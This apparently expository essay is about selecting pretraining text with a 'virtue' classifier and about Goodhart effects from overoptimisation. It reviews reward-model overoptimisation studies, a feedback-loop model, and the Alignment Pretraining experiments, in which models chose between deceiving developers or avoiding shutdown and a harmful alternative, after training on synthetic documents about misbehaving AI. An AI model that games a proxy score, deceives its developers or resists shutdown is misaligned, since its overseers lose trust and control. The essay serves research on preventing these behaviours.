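Gao suspected regressional Goodhart, but if the errors were normally distributed, that effect would only slow the improvement. A second experiment points to another cause. Gao used a separate classifier to estimate how much of each training set resembled books. This share stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60 per cent of documents, then fell sharply. It should have risen if the filter had been finding good text in general. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. The strict filter was apparently removing whole kinds of writing that people rarely link to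 on Reddit.

Nait Saada and colleagues found a related loss within the positive examples. They divided one set of positives into ten groups by classifier score and tested how well models trained on filtered web pages predicted each group. As the filter became stricter, predictions steadily improved for the highest-scoring group but became much worse for the lowest. Stricter filtering improved benchmark results in their experiments because the high-scoring positives resembled the benchmarks more closely. For a virtue classifier, the low-scoring positives might include careful posts in plain language, and a strict filter would keep few pages like them.

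The best level of strictness varies. The strictest DCLM filter worked best, and Gao didn't expect his thresholds to apply to other classifiers or tasks. These results are all for benchmark accuracy, so the point at which a filter for honest reasoning becomes too strict is unknown.

### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have studied Goodhart effects most closely in reward models, which score chatbot answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiments, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it compare pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

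They then optimised chatbot answers against the proxies by two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to produce answers that the proxy scores highly. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

For best-of-*n* sampling, this formula fitted the large model's score:

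true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, for example, the true score would be 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 100, and 0.66 for the best of 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

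Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, but proxies of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues think that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline. Their example is a proxy that learns that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough. They didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models couldn't deliberately manipulate the proxy.

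*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports overoptimisation in methods that learn from preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Adding a correction for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse, so controlling for one known confounder may not be enough to fix a virtue score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived a new law relating performance to the amount of optimisation and of preference data, which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

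Filtering a corpus once is closest to best-of-*n* sampling. Keeping the top 10 per cent of pages gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3, about the same as that from choosing the best of 26 answers. Keeping the top 1 per cent is like choosing the best of about 270. The comparison is rough, since Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

A filter can also select only from pages that already exist, and most of the people who wrote them had never heard of the filter. Reinforcement learning can produce new text at every step, including odd wording that no person would write but that the proxy rewards. Filtering once is therefore less likely than reinforcement learning to expose a virtue classifier's worst weaknesses. This protection weakens if developers use similar scores for years and the web fills with text from models trained on the selected pages.

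### When models write the next corpus

Repeated filtering could create a feedback loop. A developer filters a corpus with the virtue score and trains a model on the result. People publish the model's writing on the web, and the next crawl collects it. If the model has learned the features that the classifier scores highly, more of its writing passes the next filter.

In an invented example, 10 per cent of human-written pages contain decorative citations. The filter keeps 40 per cent of those pages and 10 per cent of all others, so pages with decorative citations make up 31 per cent of the first filtered corpus. Each new model is trained on the latest filtered corpus, produces such pages at the same rate as that corpus, and writes a fifth of the next crawl. The share of such pages in the filtered corpus rises to 40 per cent in the second round and 43 per cent in the third, then levels off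 at about 45 per cent. If models wrote four fifths of each crawl instead, the share would level off at about 93 per cent.

Existing evidence supports parts of this loop. Gao's second experiment shows that strict filtering changes the mix of text in a corpus. The Wikipedia-style rewrites show that a language model can raise a page's quality score by changing its presentation. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained on virtue-filtered text would write with more citations and hedges, or whether enough of its writing would reach later corpora to matter. The example also leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers shape a chatbot's style and conduct, which could strengthen or remove these habits.

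The same loop could also spread real care in reasoning, if models learn it from the filtered text. Repeated selection isn't always harmful, as Nait Saada and colleagues showed with two rounds of filtering. But they selected from the same web corpus both times, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when models write part of the next corpus.

### Whether selection changes a model's conduct

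A virtue filter is pointless if the text it selects doesn't affect how the trained model behaves. The closest evidence is from January 2026. *Alignment Pretraining* tests whether reading about the behaviour of AI systems changes a model's own choices. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents. They compared four versions:

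- *Unfiltered:* the ordinary text.
- *Filtered:* the same text without most discussion of AI. A list of blocked terms removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, and other documents from the corpus replaced it.
- *Misalignment added:* the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, equal to about 1 per cent of the tokens.
- *Alignment added:* the ordinary text plus the same proportion of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well.

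The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with one acceptable and one harmful option, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar material, and wrote the synthetic documents about those situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

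| Version | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

The effect of the good examples persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good examples chose the harmful option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered version. After post-training, the version trained on text about bad behaviour also did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

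They also point out that the good examples often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained very little about such decisions. If the same is true of honest reasoning, a developer might gain more from adding texts in which a writer examines a weak argument and explains its faults than from deleting weak arguments.

That is an extrapolation, because the experiment selected text by topic, not by a virtue score. Its questions offered only two options, and choosing the right one doesn't show that a model would behave well in a long conversation. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Training on the good examples lowered average results on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

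Other researchers have tried to predict such effects before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compiled more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, such as flattery and deception. Each question was about whether fine-tuning one of the models on one of the datasets would increase one of the faults. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset.

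Leading language models did poorly at this when given only a sample of the data and a description of the task. Their AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The researchers' own method reached 0.80. It uses a language model to inspect the dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly the data encourages bad behaviour. A simple regression then combines those ratings with how often the fault usually appears and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning.

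The researchers then used these ratings to help a language model remove harmful examples from 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations that had all passed a content-moderation filter. On multiple-choice questions, misconduct increased less in the four models trained on the remaining conversations than in models trained on the full set. But the results were mixed when the researchers compared this method with deleting the same number of conversations at random. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, misconduct rose by 0.09 with the ratings-guided removal and by 0.13 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

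Chen and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on small datasets, and their method looks for faults that people have already named. Neither project tests whether training a model on documents selected for honest reasoning makes it reason more honestly.

### Limiting over-selection

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) argues that some distortion is inherent in metrics. A developer can still reduce it and try to notice when it becomes serious.

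The simplest precaution is a mild threshold that removes only the worst pages. Nait Saada and colleagues advise against selecting a small "golden" set, because such sets lack diversity. A mild threshold also avoids the extreme scores where a classifier is most likely to fail, and it suits a score that, like the markers of good forecasting, mainly detects weak text. But in the earlier table, a mild threshold doesn't improve the gain in virtue relative to the gain in polish. Removing the lowest fifth of pages raises virtue by only 0.10 standard deviations and still raises polish by more than twice as much.

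Weighting pages instead of deleting them keeps some text of every kind. The filter that Gao tested worked in this way, following the method for GPT-3. It compared each page's score with a random number, so that pages with low scores sometimes passed. The reported discard rates imply the following rule for scores between 0 and 1:

chance of keeping a page = 1 ÷ (2 − score)^*α*

A page with a score of 0 had a 50 per cent chance of being kept at the mildest setting (*α* = 1) and a 0.4 per cent chance at the strictest (*α* = 8). Performance fell at the strict settings despite this rule, so weighting can't make up for a filter that is too strict.

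A developer could also weight pages so that the mix of text matches a reference set of careful examples. Nait Saada and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called CRISP, which groups similar documents and samples from the groups. Models trained on its selection predicted the reference examples better than models trained on a classifier's selection, but they did worse on a science test when those examples were a general collection of instructions and answers. Someone who wants honest reasoning more than benchmark results might accept the lower score.

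A developer can detect over-selection by withholding some signs of honest reasoning from the classifier and checking them separately. For instance, the classifier might get no information about whether a cited page supports the claim, and the developer could check this on a sample of pages at each threshold. If scores rise while the share of supported claims stays flat, the filter is selecting pages for having citations, whether or not those citations support the claims. Gao's estimate of book-like text was a check of this kind. The share of such text began to fall well before the model's results on a related language task did.

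Changing the markers from one crawl to the next would make it harder for website owners to tailor their pages to the score. New labels would also help, especially expert ratings of pages the latest filter selected. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of fresh feedback for reward models, assuming that each round behaves like the last. The gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to 16. In their formula, fresh feedback doesn't reduce the regressional part of the problem, so the filter would still select for polished writing as well as honest reasoning.

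Expert readers can also audit the selected text by comparing the top 1 per cent of pages with the next 9 per cent, much as they would when first checking the classifier. With a correlation of 0.3, this takes at least 175 pages from each group. If the top pages aren't better, the developer should loosen the threshold.

As a final check, the developer could compare three models, trained on the filtered text, on unfiltered text, and on text with the same proportion of pages deleted at random. This would take a lot of computation, since each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 processor-hours. But in that study, adding the synthetic documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a test that needs less computation might apply the filter only to that stage.

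Each model would then answer factual questions and state its confidence, and the developer would compare that confidence with the share of correct answers. Suppose the model trained on filtered text gets 95 per cent of questions about settled facts right but gives an average confidence of 75 per cent, while the other two models give an average confidence of about 93 per cent. Training on the filtered text has made that model hedge needlessly. The developer should also examine open-ended conversations, because a model could state sensible probabilities in a test and still add decorative citations to its essays.
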